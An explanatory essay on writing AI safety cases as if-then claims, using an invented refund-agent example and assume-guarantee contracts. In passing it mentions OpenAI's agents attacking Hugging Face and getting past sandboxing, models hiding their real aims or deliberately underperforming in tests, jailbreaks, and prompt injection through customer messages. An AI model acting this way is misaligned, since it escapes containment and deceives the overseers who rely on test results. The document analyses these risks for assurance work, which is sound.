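# Conditional safety claims for deployed AI systems: stating them so that others can rely on them, and handling premises that cannot be checked

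## What a safety case claims and what it takes for granted

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The system's developer or operator writes it, and a regulator or other reviewer checks it for mistakes. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers and healthcare organisations took it up later, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Since 2024, developers of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available, have also taken an interest in it.

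The words "for a stated use in a stated environment" limit what a safety case shows. A safety case for a lorry may show that it is safe on paved roads with a load of a certain weight, but not that it is safe in a field. Similarly, a safety case for an AI system shows that the system is safe provided that certain people use it, on certain inputs, with certain safeguards running. These conditions are premises, which are statements that the argument relies on. If a premise is false, the conclusion may still be true, but the safety case no longer gives a reason to believe it.

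### Where the premises sit

Every safety case has claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), a University of York method for building safety cases around machine learning components, uses the example of a self-driving car that must notice pedestrians at a crossing. The claim is that when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, its detector identifies the people on or near the crossing in their correct positions. The evidence is a set of test results. These results do not establish the claim on their own, because the detector could have passed on easy pictures or on pictures it was trained on. The argument must also show that the test pictures cover a sufficient range of what the car will encounter, that the developers kept them out of the training data, and that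 the computer that ran the tests is close enough to the one in the car.

Safety engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at York developed in the 1990s. By 2014 about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. Claims appear in the diagram as goals, a strategy describes how a goal breaks down into smaller goals, and references to data or results appear at the bottom. Premises appear at the side. An assumption box holds a statement that the author does not argue for at that point. A context box points to a description, for instance of the roads and weather in which the car will drive. This description is also a premise, because the top claim in the York pattern is that the component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment. The claim does not cover a car in any other environment.

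The case for the detector starts from safety requirements set by the engineers of the whole car, and an assumption box in the same pattern contains the assumption that these requirements are correct. Hawkins and colleagues place the support for this assumption in the safety case for the whole car, so a reader who receives only the detector's case has to take it on trust.

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is another notation for safety cases. It places premises inside the argument step as side conditions, which must be true for the smaller claims to add up to the larger one. Suppose the smaller claims are that the detector works in rain, in fog and in sunshine, and the larger claim is that it works on the road. The side condition is that the car will not meet any other weather, such as snow. Feakins and colleagues found a frontier AI example in CAE in which the claim that a system poses no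 risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. They object that the example doesn't explain how the evidence supports the claim. Without an argument step, there is also nowhere to state the conditions under which the evidence supports the claim.

Authors partly choose which statements in a safety case to support and which to take as premises. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a safety case for a model that learns by arguing against another AI before a judge. A developer who uses the sketch has to defend four claims, including that the model's error rate will stay within a fixed bound during deployment, while training continues. But the developer assumes that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough. Another author could have argued for the quality of the human input and assumed that the error rate would stay within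 the bound.

### Premises about the system, its environment and its oversight

Some premises concern the system itself. In another of the York examples, the developer of a cancer screening model may rely on the hospital using certain types and configurations of X-ray device, because the model may perform differently on others. A developer may also assume that the hardware can run the model fast enough. Engineers can usually check such premises by inspecting the equipment, at least at installation.

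Premises about the environment concern the conditions in which the system is used, and they can become false even if nobody changes the system. Hawkins and colleagues mention models that predict which COVID-19 patients in intensive care will die. The predictions are highly sensitive to a hospital's criteria for admitting patients to intensive care, which vary with demand and the number of beds. If the hospital fills up and starts admitting only the sickest patients to intensive care, the model's environment has changed.

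The last kind concerns the people who oversee the system. The more closely an independent clinician checks the screening model's output, the higher the error rates its developer can tolerate, which makes human oversight attractive to the author of a safety case. But people tend to accept a machine's output, a habit known as automation bias. If the clinician approves every result without looking, safety depends entirely on a model whose developer accepted higher error rates because someone was supposed to check its output.

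A deployment premise is any premise about who uses the system, how or where they use it, or under what oversight. An oversight premise is a deployment premise that says people will notice harmful behaviour and stop it. Developers can test a good deal about their own system, but deployment premises depend largely on what other people do later.

### A classifier in the dark

The York guidance gives an example of a deployment premise failing. A developer builds an object classifier and assumes that people will use it only in good light. The assumption may come from the limits of the sensors, from how people used earlier systems, or from the images the developer had for training and testing. If someone then uses the system in low light, its classifications may no longer meet the safety requirements. The classifier has not changed, and its test results are still correct for good light.

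Hawkins and colleagues therefore require developers to record such assumptions, monitor the key ones for as long as the system operates, and have a mechanism ready to limit the risk when one fails. In their example, a self-driving car has a pedestrian detector designed only for daylight. The car measures the light and hands control back to a human driver when the light drops below the level specified in the description of the operating environment.

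This works because light is easy to measure and the developer can write down a threshold. But the remedy adds the premise that the driver is awake and ready to take the wheel, which a light sensor cannot check.

### A refund agent

In an invented example, a retailer uses an AI agent, a language model that can take actions through software tools, to issue refunds to customers. The agent's developer has written a safety case for the safety property that no more than 10,000 euros is wrongly refunded in a month. A refund is wrong if the customer had no right to it. The argument relies on four premises.

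- P1: requests come only from logged-in customers.
- P2: a person reviews every refund above 200 euros before payment. There are about 1,000 of these a month.
- P3: the agent can move money only through the refund tool.
- P4: every refund is logged.

P1 is a premise about the environment, and it rules out strangers claiming money for other people's orders. P3 is about the system, and it matters because if the agent could also issue vouchers or change a customer's bank details, money could leave by a route the argument does not cover. P3 is also a deployment premise, because the retailer's own engineers could connect a new tool next month. P4 does not prevent wrong refunds, but without a complete log the retailer could not add up the month's losses to check whether they were within the limit.

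P2, the oversight premise, covers a thousand refunds a month of more than 200 euros each, which total over 200,000 euros. If fifty of these, or one in twenty, are wrong, the limit is broken even if every other refund is correct. P2 does not cover refunds of 200 euros or less, which no reviewer sees before payment. For those, the developer needs evidence about the agent's own judgement, such as tests on a large number of past requests.

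### Practice in 2026

Much of the published work on frontier AI safety cases consists of sketches and templates. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme in 2024, and its researchers have since outlined how a developer might argue that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks, or that it could not do serious damage even if it tried. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, which set out how the companies will manage severe risks. Developers also publish documents that resemble safety cases under other names, such as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which has numbered claims, a core argument and a list of limitations. Legal duties also encourage such documents. For example, in May OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices align with California's transparency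 law for frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

OpenAI made the most explicit commitment on September 28, 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for its results.) This is a weaker demand than a full safety case, which OpenAI described as an "aspirational north star". It conceded that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

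OpenAI requires someone from another team to look for weaknesses in the safety case and write a dissent report, which the training team must answer, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the training run. Two of the rules deal with premises that fail. If someone discovers a problem that may invalidate the safety case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI must start its plan for pausing every affected run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically, so training does not continue while the person who should be watching is absent.

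These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI excluded both internal and external deployment, so the guidelines don't cover premises like P1 and P2. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure whether the guidelines would be enough but thought fully implementing them would put OpenAI far ahead of where things stood. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, and described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public.

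By December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had proposed something similar for the whole industry. Companies would demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set capability threshold, according to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek technology outlet InfoCom. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce this. They favour basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Outsiders cannot verify the perplexity values OpenAI has published because they come from the company's internal code.

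### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues think that frontier AI developers use the term "safety case" but omit much of the method. One of them, Ibrahim Habli, also co-wrote the York guidance, so this is the view of a particular school. Advocates of AI safety cases point to the record of safety cases in safety-critical industries, but that record is a reason to use them for AI only if developers also adopt the techniques that produced it.

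Their main complaint is that frontier AI developers mostly leave the safety case until the end, when they test the finished model, find nothing dangerous and conclude that it is safe to deploy. Safety engineers start a safety case when development starts and maintain it until the system goes out of service. The authors give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, where testing against bird strikes is one step among many.

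They also object to the narrow range of harms considered. An influential framework by Clymer and colleagues considers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Under that definition, the refund agent giving away the retailer's money would not count as a hazard unless the losses reached billions.

The complaint about timing seems right to me for deployment premises. A premise that was true at release can become false three months later, and the document won't reflect the change unless someone updates it.

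Their proposed replacement is harder to judge. It is a GSN diagram covering two hazards, a model that hides its real aims and a model that helps people build weapons of mass destruction, with separate controls for development, deployment and the period after release. Its evidence comes from published research rather than any one real system, so the diagram illustrates a form of argument but doesn't test whether that form catches more problems. They also accept that mathematical proof methods will probably struggle with large neural networks, and that frontier AI lacks the industry standards from which engineers in other fields derive their safety requirements.

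OpenAI's September guidelines address part of the complaint because they also cover training. But they treat training and deployment separately. Feakins and colleagues warn against dividing a safety case into stages this way, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next.

### Why the boundaries are hard to draw

The York guidance is mainly for models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. The developer of such a model knows what kind of input it will receive and can check statistically that new inputs stay close to the training data. A general-purpose model accepts almost any text and may work on a task for hours, so the conditions under which it is safe are much harder to describe in advance.

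OpenAI ran into this with a model trained for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use inside the company produced new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access. A safety case based on the earlier evaluations would have needed the premise that they covered the ways the model could fail, which a short period of ordinary use refuted.

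An agent can also affect the conditions that its safety case takes for granted. A classifier cannot influence the light, but an agent with tools may find a way around the barriers its developer relied on. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone (running a model in a sealed-off computing environment) to contain highly capable models. P3 is a premise that the agent could affect, because it depends on the agent having no other way to move money.

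The refund agent's task is far narrower, but its boundaries are still incomplete. P1 specifies who may write to the agent but not what they write. A logged-in customer can send a forged receipt or a message with hidden instructions to approve the refund, and the developer cannot list every such message beforehand.

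## Restating a safety conclusion as an if–then claim

The refund agent's developer concludes that the retailer will wrongly refund no more than 10,000 euros in a month. A retailer who reads only that sentence may take it for a promise about its own shop. But the developer assumed P1 to P4 to reach this conclusion, and it has no control over the shop. It can instead claim that if P1 to P4 hold, the retailer will wrongly refund no more than 10,000 euros in a month. This claim is weaker, but the developer can make it without assuming anything about the shop.

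Logicians call this step conditional proof. Suppose an argument derives a safety property S from evidence E together with premises A. Then the evidence on its own supports "if A then S". The author assumes A, derives S, and drops the assumption by writing it into the conclusion. The deduction theorem is the formal version:

If E, A ⊢ S, then E ⊢ A → S.

The sign ⊢ means that the statement on its right follows from the statements on its left, and the arrow means "if … then". If there are several premises, A stands for all of them joined by "and".

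A strict if–then claim is false only when all its premises hold and the property does not. Suppose the retailer wrongly refunds 15,000 euros in a month when its reviewers are on strike. P2 is false that month, so the loss does not refute the developer's claim. If the same loss occurs in a month when all four premises hold, the claim is false.

Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, also arrives at an if–then claim, but starts from incomplete arguments. He reasons that if some premises only suggest a conclusion c, there must be a missing assumption a that would make them imply it. Whoever makes the argument can add a to the premises or weaken the conclusion to "c OR NOT a". For example, "the retailer stays within the limit, or someone skips a review" means the same as "if nobody skips a review, the retailer stays within the limit".

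### Who answers for what

The developer is responsible for showing that the limit holds if the premises do, and the retailer, as the relying party, is responsible for the premises. The retailer must discharge each premise, either by showing that it holds in its own shop or by finding another supplier's claim whose conclusion matches it. Once the retailer has discharged all four, it can rely on the limit unconditionally, without repeating the developer's tests.

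This division is only fair if the right premises go into the if-part. Suppose the developer tested the agent on past requests, and its staff marked each one as deserving a refund or not. The argument relies on those marks being correct. If the developer wrote "if our staff marked the test requests correctly" into the claim, the retailer would be responsible for work it never saw. The if-part should contain premises about the deployment, and the developer should support premises about its own tests with evidence.

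Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson drew a similar line in the 1990s in requirements engineering, the study of what a system is supposed to achieve. They separated the machine that engineers will build from the environment, the part of the real world that matters to the project. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* reproduces their definitions. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) describes a requirement as a condition on the environment. A specification is a restricted kind of requirement that contains enough information for programmers to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment.

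Zave and Jackson's rule is that the specification, together with facts about the world, must entail the requirement. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach it as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula" and call the facts domain knowledge. For requirements, Zave writes, the environment "is the only thing". In the refund example, the requirement concerns money and what customers are owed. A specification might be "hold every refund above 200 euros until an approval arrives". The software can meet this specification while an employee approves every refund without reading the request, so the specification doesn't entail the requirement without a fact about what the employee does.

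Conditional proof turns their rule into an if–then claim: given the specification, if the facts about the world hold, the system meets the requirement. Rushby uses the same distinction when he lists what assurance has to establish. The specification must satisfy the requirements "given the assumptions", and the implementation must satisfy the specification under the same assumptions. A developer can defend both of these claims. Separately, assurance has to establish that the assumptions correctly describe the world, which is the part a relying party takes over, and that the requirements match what the customer wants. The retailer should check this last point too, because an agent that refused every refund would stay within the 10,000 euro limit.

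### Rewriting the refund agent's safety case

The developer first collects the premises, including unlabelled ones, some of which are in definitions. For instance, whether a refund is wrong depends on the retailer's returns policy. If the retailer shortens its returns period from 60 days to 30, some refunds that were right become wrong, although the agent behaves as before. The word "reviews" in P2 also needs a definition, since it could mean reading the request or just clicking a button.

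The context and scope also contain premises. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) recommends that the context describe the system, its environment and how people are meant to use it. Any of these descriptions can be wrong for a particular shop. Safety case notations keep such statements apart from the main claims. Rushby thinks this separation is unnecessary because ordinary subclaims can do the same job. Whichever notation the developer used, the developer should copy these statements into the claim itself, since a retailer who receives the claim without the diagram won't otherwise see them.

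Next, the developer names the system and its version, because test results don't support the claim if the tests ran on different software from the software in use. For the refund agent, the version has to cover the language model, its instructions and its tools. This is harder than for ordinary software. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many AI applications run on a model that another company maintains and may update outside the application owner's control. The developer can use a contract to keep the model version fixed, or state that the claim no longer applies once the model changes.

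The claim also needs to state the uses and the period it covers. Rushby attributes the success of aircraft certification partly to the short period it has to cover at first. Flight tests can support confidence in the first six months, when few aircraft of the type are flying, though they cannot show that the type will fly for decades without a catastrophic failure. Those six months then provide evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet. The refund agent's developer could likewise make its claim for six months and renew it based on experience.

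The safety property should be measurable. A limit on wrong refunds of "no more than 10,000 euros in a calendar month" is measurable if the claim also specifies who decides whether a refund was wrong. No event at the retailer would clearly refute a vaguer claim such as "the agent issues refunds responsibly", and frontier AI developers mostly write claims of this vaguer kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found no company that set a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards).

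Then the developer attaches the evidence to the steps it supports. Tests on past requests support the estimate of expected losses from refunds of 200 euros or less. Inspection of the payment software supports the step that larger refunds wait for approval. This evidence doesn't show that the retailer has hired any reviewers, and it doesn't need to, because it supports only the if–then claim.

Finally, the developer says what would show each premise false.

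| Premise | An observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| P1: requests come only from logged-in customers | A request in the log from a session without a login |
| P2: a person reviews every refund above 200 euros before payment | A refund of 250 euros that left the account before anyone opened the request |
| P3: the agent can move money only through the refund tool | A voucher that the agent issued, or a bank detail that it changed |
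| P4: every refund is logged | A refund on the bank statement with no entry in the log |

The rewritten claim reads as follows:

> This claim applies for six months to release 1 of the refund agent, with the language model, instructions and tools listed in the test report, when it handles customer refunds under the returns policy of the same date. If P1 to P4 all hold throughout a calendar month, the retailer wrongly refunds no more than 10,000 euros that month, as judged by its auditor.

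### Four faults to test for

If a premise is false, the claim is still true but useless. A retailer that lets people ask for refunds without logging in cannot rely on the claim above, because P1 is false there. An author can make almost any claim easier to defend by adding premises until hardly any deployment satisfies them all. For example, a developer could add the premises that no customer ever attempts fraud and that the agent never misreads a request. A simple test is whether someone can name a real deployment in which all the premises hold.

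Premises can also contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the developer could then "prove" a limit of zero euros. Suppose that, to match the retailer's advertising, someone adds the premise that the agent pays every refund as soon as a customer asks. This contradicts P2, which requires a review before payment. Such mistakes are easy to make when several people add premises at different times, and Rushby notes that an author who adds a missing assumption may have to adjust the existing ones to stay consistent with it. Trying to describe one ordinary day at the retailer in which every premise holds would expose the contradiction.

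Some premises restate the conclusion. "If the retailer uses the agent safely" is the obvious case, since the retailer would have to know that its losses were within the limit to know that the premise held. "Reviewers stop every wrong refund" is a less obvious case, but for refunds above 200 euros it assumes what the developer is supposed to show. The developer can catch this by asking whether the retailer could check the premise without first adding up the wrong refunds.

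The claim in the box above has the remaining fault, a missing premise. P2 requires a person to review each large refund, but not to reject the wrong ones. A reviewer who reads every request carefully and approves them all satisfies P2, and the retailer could still lose far more than 10,000 euros. The developer needs to add a premise about how many wrong refunds the reviewers stop.

No mechanical test finds omissions. Rushby recommends that independent reviewers challenge the argument by asking "what if this happens" and "what if that is not true", and that the author record their challenges and the answers. A specific reason to doubt a claim or a step in its argument is called a defeater. When the worry is that a list of hazards is incomplete, Rushby has the author state that these are the only hazards, and support that statement by describing how people searched for others and how well the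 search method has worked before. In a conditional claim, the developer has to assert that statement and not make it one of the conditions. A condition such as "if we have forgotten nothing" would protect the developer from ever being wrong, and no retailer could show that it had been met.

### What a sale week does to the claim

In a strict if–then claim, if A implies S, then A together with any other condition B also implies S. B could be a sale week with ten times the usual number of requests. Suppose the agent wrongly pays out 2,000 euros in refunds of 200 euros or less in a normal week, or 8,000 euros in a four-week month. At the same error rate, it wrongly pays out 20,000 euros in the sale week, which brings that month's total to 26,000 euros even if reviewers stop every wrong refund above 200 euros.

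So the strict claim was false from the start, because it set no cap on the number of small refunds. The developer can either restrict the claim to the volume of requests that the tests support or claim only that the retailer will probably stay within the limit.

A probable claim, by contrast, can become improbable when someone adds a condition. Suppose the retailer holds one sale a year and breaks the limit only in that month. The probability of S given A is then eleven in twelve, or about 92%. Given A and a sale, it is zero. Both figures are correct, but a retailer that relies on the 92% when planning its sale will be badly misled. The relying party usually knows things about its own situation that the author did not, so a probability is of little use to it unless the author says which conditions the figure averages over.

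Saying "we are 90% confident that if A then S" can also mislead. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the retailer will keep to the premises, and that the agent always breaks the limit when the retailer does. Then "A is false or S is true" has a probability of 90% because A is probably false, but the probability of S given A is zero. The retailer needs to know the probability of S given A, so the developer should state that.

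It also matters whether the probability is part of the claim or describes confidence in it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, illustrate the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster whose predictions of sun have been wrong one time in twenty can predict sun with 95% confidence, although the forecast itself contains no probability. A developer may accept lower confidence in a strong claim, such as "losses never exceed the limit", or seek higher confidence in a weaker one, such as "losses exceed the limit in at most one month in twenty".

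Over a long period, the strong claim can be more useful, even if it is in some doubt. Rushby gives the probability that a system gets through n uses without failing as p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ, where p is the probability that it has no faults and q is the chance that a faulty system fails on each use. If p is 90%, the result is at least 90% for any n. By contrast, an agent with an independent 99% chance of staying within its limit each month has only about a 55% chance of doing so for five years.

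### Arguments that new information would not overturn

To guard against conclusions that new information would overturn, Rushby starts with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice sees a clock showing two o'clock and believes that is the time. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. She has a reason for her belief, but learning that the clock had stopped would undermine it. A justification is indefeasible if no new information would change the belief or, more realistically, if nobody who has searched thoroughly can think of any that would.

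Rushby and Robin Bloomfield later built this criterion into a method for safety cases. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), calls for arguments that are mainly deductive, so that the subclaims at each step imply the claim above them. It permits inductive steps, in which the subclaims only make the claim likely, "if absolutely necessary". A finished case also records the defeaters that its authors have answered. Under this method, the sale week is a defeater that the developer should have found and answered before calling the case complete.

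Conditional proof requires every step to be deductive. If a step only makes its conclusion likely, the author gets "if A then probably S", which causes the same trouble as in the sale week example. Rushby allows uncertainty only where evidence enters the argument. People judge whether the test results are strong enough to treat a subclaim as settled and, if so, reason deductively from it. Deductive steps also let reviewers check a large case one step at a time.

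The usual objection is that evidence about AI is rarely good enough to settle anything. Lee and colleagues argue that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand, and often have no stable right answers to test against. Developers may only be able to show that a system does no worse than the people or software it replaces, even though nobody certified those either. This makes the argument more statistical and less deductive. Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a small, seven-component part of a published safety case for cyber misuse. To be 95% confident in the claim, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, which they expect to be very hard to reach. That calculation treats the components as independent and requires all of them to be true, so a case with several separate lines of support might reach the same overall confidence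 more easily.

Rushby concedes that cases for autonomous systems in unpredictable environments "cannot be watertight". He would still search for everything that could go wrong, but he would accept weaker evidence and rely more on monitoring the system while it runs. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) goes further and treats openness to revision as "a feature (and not a bug)". Many effects of a technology only become apparent once people use it, so a method that ignored this would be overconfident.

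The objection is strong for the refund agent's judgement, because nobody can list every message a customer might send. It is weaker for the software that holds large refunds until someone approves them, because that software is short, it behaves the same way every time, and engineers can inspect it completely. The developer should therefore split its claim into a strict one, that the refund tool issues no refund above 200 euros without approval, and a probabilistic one about losses on smaller refunds, for a stated volume and mix of requests.

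### How far developers state their assumptions

All of this requires developers to write down their premises. Stelling and her co-authors at SaferAI checked whether frontier developers do so in their safety frameworks. Their assessment, published in December 2025 and revised in 2026, covers the twelve companies that published frameworks after promising to at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

The authors scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed every score. One criterion is whether a company states the assumptions behind its assurance processes, meaning its measures against losing control of a model. One such assumption is that the model has not deliberately underperformed in tests without anyone noticing. To score highly,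 the company must also justify its assumptions, for instance by stress-testing them.

| Score for stating assumptions | Meaning on the authors' scale | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Moderately addressed | Google DeepMind |
| 25% | Partially addressed | Meta |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 0% | Not mentioned | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Even the top score reflects little detail. Google DeepMind acknowledged that assurance processes depend on assumptions, such as what a model is inclined to do, but didn't state them for particular processes. Meta got 25% for recognising that deception could make test results unreliable. The overall ranking is a poor guide to how well companies state their assumptions, because this criterion accounts for less than 1% of the total. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, but scored only 10% on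 this criterion.

Stelling and colleagues scored public documents and did not look at system cards, research papers or internal practice, so a company may state its assumptions elsewhere. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which was replaced in February 2026. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, and the authors say their scoring involves judgement. More importantly for conditional claims, the criterion concerns technical assumptions about models, so a company could score 100% on it without saying anything about who uses its system or who reviews its output.

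The frameworks do contain another kind of if–then statement, such as a company's promise to put certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain level of capability. A company can keep this commitment to act and still cause harm if the safeguards are too weak. To turn the commitment into a safety claim, the company would have to show that the safeguards keep the risk below the level it has said it will accept. No company scored above 50% for showing this, and half scored 10% or less.

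## Combining if–then claims from several suppliers

The refund agent sends instructions to a payment provider, which moves the money. If the provider pays some refunds twice, the retailer can lose more than 10,000 euros in a month even when P1 to P4 all hold. The developer cannot test the provider's systems, but the provider may publish a conditional claim of its own. The retailer then has two if–then claims and needs to know whether it can combine them.

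Software engineers call such a claim an assume–guarantee contract, written as a pair (A, G). A describes what a component needs from its surroundings, and G describes what it delivers as long as A holds. *Pacti* (2023) presents a tool for calculating with these contracts and defines a component as an implementation of a contract if it satisfies G in every environment that satisfies A. These contracts are specifications and have no legal force.

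*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) describes a circuit that assumes a 0 or a 1 on each input line. If a line carries a voltage halfway between the two, the circuit will not produce an output in the intended range. When two components run together, each is part of the other's environment. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) gives the example of a car's motor, which is part of the gearbox's environment.

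### Matching a guarantee to an assumption

Suppose one supplier claims that A₁ implies G₁, and another claims that A₂ implies G₂. If the first supplier's guarantee, G₁, implies the second supplier's assumption, A₂, the claims form a chain, and anyone who establishes A₁ can conclude G₂. The guarantee may be stronger than the assumption requires. A developer who assumes payment within a day can rely on a provider that pays within an hour, but not on one that pays within a week.

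The payment provider and the agent's developer make these claims. An identifier is a number that the refund tool attaches to each payment instruction.

| Supplier | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Payment provider | Every instruction comes from the retailer's refund tool and has an identifier | It pays each identifier at most once, and never more than the instructed amount |
| Agent's developer, release 1 | P1 to P4 hold, reviewers reject a stated share of wrong refunds, and the provider pays each refund at most once | The retailer wrongly refunds no more than 10,000 euros a month, and the refund tool sends one instruction per refund |

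The provider guarantees at most one payment per identifier, while the developer assumes at most one per refund. The guarantee implies the assumption only because the refund tool sends a single instruction for each refund. Given that fact, the retailer no longer has to establish anything about double payments. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) uses the term "bridge formula" for a statement that serves as one component's guarantee and the other's assumption. Finding one is often the main work in combining two claims.

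Suppose the developer adds a retry feature in release 2. If the provider does not answer within 30 seconds, the refund tool sends the instruction again with a new identifier. Sometimes the provider has already paid and only its answer was lost, so it receives two instructions with different identifiers and pays both. If this happens to one in twenty of the refunds above 200 euros, the double payments alone exceed the 10,000 euro limit.

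Neither supplier made a false claim. The provider paid once for each identifier. The developer assumed that the provider would pay each refund once, and that assumption was false, so the loss does not refute the developer's claim. P1 to P4 can all hold too: the customers logged in, a person reviewed each large refund before payment, the money moved through the refund tool, and the log contains both payments. The fault is in the combination, which neither supplier tested. The developer can fix it by making each retry reuse the original identifier, so that the provider recognises the repeat.

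### Replacing one component

The retailer could have caught the problem by applying the substitution rule, under which a replacement may assume no more than the original and must guarantee no less. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) states the rule in terms of behaviours, which are complete histories of what a system and its surroundings do. The replacement must accept every behaviour of its surroundings that the original accepted, and must not produce any behaviour that the original's guarantee excluded.

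Release 1 guaranteed one instruction per refund and release 2 does not, so release 2 fails the test. But a retailer that had been told only about the 10,000 euro limit would see no difference, because the limit is the same in both releases. The developer's claim therefore has to include any guarantee that other suppliers' claims depend on, even if the retailer has no direct interest in it.

The same source gives a formula for the contract of two components together:

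G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ not (G₁ ∩ G₂)

Each letter stands for a set of behaviours, ∩ means "and", and ∪ means "or". A behaviour that breaks A₁ counts as meeting G₁, because the first supplier promised nothing about it. The combined system delivers both guarantees. Its surroundings have to satisfy both assumptions, except in behaviours that the guarantees already rule out. This exception removes any assumption that another component's guarantee implies.

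The retailer's final claim should also omit details that only connect the components, such as identifiers. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) treats this as a calculation that removes the internal variables but keeps the information from the formulas that contained them. Deleting the word "identifier" from the provider's claim would lose that information. Both claims would then read "at most once" and appear to match even after the retry feature had broken the combination.

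### Claims that assume each other

Suppose the developer repairs the retry feature differently, by having the refund tool check with the provider whether a refund has already been paid. The developer now claims that the tool never sends a second instruction for a paid refund if the provider's payment reports are correct. Duplicate instructions cause errors in the provider's records, so the provider claims that its reports are correct if the tool never sends a second instruction for a paid refund. Each guarantee implies the other's assumption, but this alone does not show that either guarantee holds unconditionally.

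"If P then Q" and "if Q then P" don't together establish P or Q, because both claims are true when P and Q are both false. If the tool sends duplicates and the provider's reports are wrong, each supplier can point out that its assumption failed. Under the formula for combined contracts, the combined assumption for two such claims is "P or Q", so someone has to establish at least one of the two by other means.

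Abadi and Lamport show that some circular arguments are nevertheless valid. In their example, one program repeatedly sets a variable c to the value of d, while another repeatedly sets d to the value of c. Both variables start at 0. The first program keeps c at 0 forever if d is always 0, and the second keeps d at 0 forever if c is always 0. When the programs run together, both variables do stay at 0. The same argument fails for the claims that c eventually becomes 1 if d does, and that d eventually becomes 1 if c does. Each program satisfies its claim, because it would copy a 1 from the other variable, but when they run together, neither variable ever becomes 1.

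The two cases differ because a program can break "always 0" only at a particular instant. Both guarantees hold at the start, and if both have held up to one step, each program's claim ensures that its own guarantee holds at the next. By induction, neither guarantee is ever broken. A failure to become 1 happens at no particular instant, so this argument cannot rule it out. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission". In this literature, a "safety property" is one that can fail only at a particular instant, which is narrower than the everyday meaning.

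The circle between the developer and the provider concerns two safety properties. When the shop opens, the tool has sent no duplicates and the provider has made no wrong reports, and the first duplicate or wrong report would break one of the claims. But the retailer could not accept a circle in which the agent closes a customer's case once the provider has paid and the provider pays once the agent has closed the case, because both companies could keep their word while the customer waited forever.

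The induction needs a slightly stronger claim than "A implies G". A plain implication is judged over the whole history, so it remains true even if a system breaks its guarantee first, provided its environment breaks the assumption later. Abadi and Lamport therefore require the guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than the assumption.

The refund agent's claim has the same weakness. Suppose the agent has wrongly refunded 12,000 euros by the 20th of the month, and a reviewer skips a review on the 28th. The agent exceeded the 10,000-euro limit while all the premises held. But because P2 did not hold throughout the month, the loss does not refute the claim. The developer should instead claim that wrong refunds in the month stay within 10,000 euros until at least one step after a premise first fails.

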